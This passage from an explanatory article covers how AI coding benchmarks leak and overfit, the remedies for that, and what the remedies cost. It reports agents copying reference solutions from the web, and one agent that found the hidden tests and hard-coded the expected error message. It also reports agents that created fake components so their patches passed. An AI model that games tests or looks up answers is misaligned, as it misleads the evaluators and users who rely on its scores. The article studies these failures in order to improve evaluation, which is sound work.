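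Similarly, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), the paper on Scale AI's revision of the benchmark, reports that one frontier model had copied reference solutions from the web on 351 tasks that it solved. It still solved 237 of them when the researchers blocked the source site. The paper also cites a separate revision, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, which reran a model with the leaks blocked. In that rerun, 186 passes became failures and 15 failures became passes. If the comparison covered all 731 public tasks, the model's score fell by about 23 percentage points.

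Some of these drops may occur because a restricted agent also loses legitimate help, such as documentation, that programmers normally use. The size of the effect also depends on the instructions, and Jain saw more attempts to find answers when the prompt told agents to work without stopping.

Agents occasionally find the hidden tests themselves. In one of Jain's cases, an agent did so and hard-coded the error message the tests expected. This kind of leak hides gaming, whereas a copied fix is usually a correct program but doesn't show whether the agent could have written it.

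Something an agent leaves behind in the grading environment can also affect the verdict. Dan and colleagues describe agents that could not download a software component and created a fake one outside their patch. The agents' programs passed in the environment where they had worked, but failed when the researchers applied the same patches to a clean copy.

### Choosing systems by their held-out scores

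Held-out scores can leak information about the tests even if no agent sees them. Suppose a team builds ten versions of an agent, each with a true gaming rate of 20%, and measures each on 150 programs that pass the shallow suite. By chance, the lowest of the ten measured rates will be about 15% on average. If the team releases that version and reports its measured rate, the figure will be about five points too low on average. Selecting on visible scores biases them in the same way, but a held-out suite can reveal that bias. It can't do so here because the team used it to select the version.

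This error is manageable if the team lists the versions before running any of them. Let n be the number of held-out tests, and treat them as a random sample of the tests that matter. For one program, the chance that its measured pass rate is wrong by more than t is at most 2e^(−2nt²). For m programs chosen in advance, the chance that any of their rates is wrong by that much is at most 2m·e^(−2nt²). Keeping this chance below 5%, with t at five percentage points, takes:

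- 738 tests for one program
- 2,120 tests for 1,000 programs
- 3,501 tests for a million programs.

The required number of tests grows only with the logarithm of m, but the calculation assumes that nobody used the scores to write the programs. Any set of tests is a little easier for some wrong programs than for others, so a developer who builds on the highest-scoring programs will drift toward programs that suit that set.

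Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) showed in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* that if each question may depend on earlier answers and the grader reports ordinary scores, the number of test items may have to grow in proportion to the number of questions. A hundred times as many questions would then need about a hundred times as many items. Adding random noise to each answer reduces the growth to roughly the square root of the number of questions, so the same increase would need about ten times as many items.

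A developer who sees only total scores can still raise a program's score on held-out tests without making it more correct. Suppose that each of 100 held-out tests expects True or False, with no pattern. A developer writes 101 functions, each of which gives an arbitrary but repeatable answer to every input. The best of them will get about 62 or 63 tests right by luck. If the developer reverses every function that scored below 50 and combines all 101 by majority vote, the result will pass about 79 tests on average, because most of the functions are now right on slightly more than half of the tests. On new tests, the combined function will still be right half the time.

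Larger held-out suites reduce the overfitting caused by reusing them but do not remove it. In a simulation for *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork and colleagues (2015) used 10,000 held-out items with random labels and 10,000 features unrelated to them. Keeping the features that happened to match the labels in both the training and held-out data gave a reported accuracy of over 63%, although the true accuracy was 50%.

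Worst cases like these require someone to exploit the scores systematically, and ordinary practice has often been less harmful. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public and final rankings in over a hundred Kaggle competitions, where contestants saw their public scores throughout. It found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) reached a similar conclusion for AI agents that design machine learning models. The agents repeatedly checked their models against the same validation data, but their validation scores stayed close to their scores on separate data on all eight tasks. When agents could read the validation data and were told to maximize their score at all costs, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on separate data in 38 of 102 saved results.

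Code benchmarks have less protection than these studies suggest because their test suites are much smaller. Bertran and colleagues used at least 5,000 validation items per task, while SpecBench averages 93 held-out tests.

Agent developers sometimes use a benchmark's own tasks to choose between versions of an agent. Some systems automatically improve the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, by trying changes and keeping those that help. *TransHarness* (2026) identifies one such system that searches for improvements and reports results on the same tasks, and another that uses feedback from held-out tasks to choose between versions. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested automatic harness improvement on 89 command-line tasks. Even on the tasks used for the search, the average score rose only from 67.6%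 to 69.7%, and the improvements carried over to other tasks only to a limited extent.

Holding out tasks from the same benchmark would not catch every such problem. *Bad Genius* (2026) points out that a shortcut based on how a whole benchmark works will succeed on its held-out tasks too.

### What the remedies cost

Each remedy protects against some leaks and leaves others open.

| Remedy | What it protects against | What it leaves open | Main cost |
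|---|---|---|---|
| Private suite | Training on the tests, and looking them up | Repeated use of its scores | Original tasks are expensive, and outsiders can't check them |
| Fresh tasks | Training on older material | Looking up answers, if the tasks are public | Someone must keep writing and checking tasks, and scores from different sets are hard to compare |
| Limited score reports | Repeated use | Training and run-time leaks | Developers learn less about what went wrong |
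| Newly generated tests | Programs fitted to the old tests | Memorized or copied solutions | New tests may reject correct programs |
| Isolated environment | Looking up answers during the run | Memorized solutions and repeated use | Agents lose legitimate help, and the setup takes work |

A private test suite is safer if the code it tests is private too. Scale AI built SWE-Bench Pro partly from companies' proprietary code. For the rest, it chose public projects with copyleft licenses, which require anyone who distributes modified versions to share them on the same terms. Scale expected these licenses to discourage AI companies from training on the code. OpenAI still found some contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, though less than in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI also recommends password protection and canary strings, which are distinctive pieces of text that let developers find and remove a benchmark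 from their training data, but the strings work only if developers filter for them.

Limiting score reports can do surprisingly little harm to performance. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) proposed a leaderboard that changes a contestant's score only when a new entry beats the previous best by a clear margin. Its worst-case error grows with the cube root of the logarithm of the number of entries, rather than with the square root of the number of entries. Bertran and colleagues went further and told agents only whether each model beat the previous best. On all eight tasks, these agents did at least as well as those that saw full scores.

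The mathematical guarantee is much weaker for a small suite. With 50 submissions, up to seven improvements and 5,000 validation items, Bertran and colleagues' general formula gives a margin of error between 2.4 and 4.7 points. With 93 items, the same formula gives 17 to 34 points. A benchmark of that size would do better to limit the number of submissions or reserve one suite for a single final measurement. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) does both. It sets a fixed limit on evaluations during the search and keeps a final set of tasks inaccessible until the end.

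Isolated environments differ in strictness. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a setup that blocks a list of websites, but it warns that stronger models may find other ways around it. Epoch AI, a research group, allows no network access in its *SWE-bench Verified* evaluations. Dan and colleagues allow a connection only to the model. With only that connection, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, but the public fixes are older than the model, so it may have remembered some of them despite the isolation.

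### Secrecy and inspection

Keeping tests secret also prevents outsiders from finding their faults. Because OpenAI could read the tests and reference solutions for SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks, it could estimate that about 30% of those tasks were broken. An outsider who saw only scores could not have told an unfair test from a difficult task.

Scale's own review shows how much inspection a benchmark may need. Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 public tasks and discarded 89. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the reported faults. An AI agent compared each task's instructions with its tests and reference patch. The researchers then ran strong agents on every task and had a model examine the failures, which exposed 39 more suspect tasks. For each repaired instruction, an engineer who had not seen the original task or the solution wrote a program from the new text. The researchers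 accepted the repair only if that program passed the hidden tests. Outsiders cannot run these checks on a secret suite, so they have to trust that its owner did.

A compromise is to publish a random sample of the tasks and keep the rest private. If outsiders found faults in 15 of 50 published tasks, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of faulty tasks in the whole suite would run from 19% to 44%. That would show a serious problem, but it would not identify the faulty tasks that are still hidden, and the 50 published tasks could no longer be used as held-out tests. Giving independent reviewers confidential access would keep all the tasks held out, but everyone else would have to trust the reviewers' findings.
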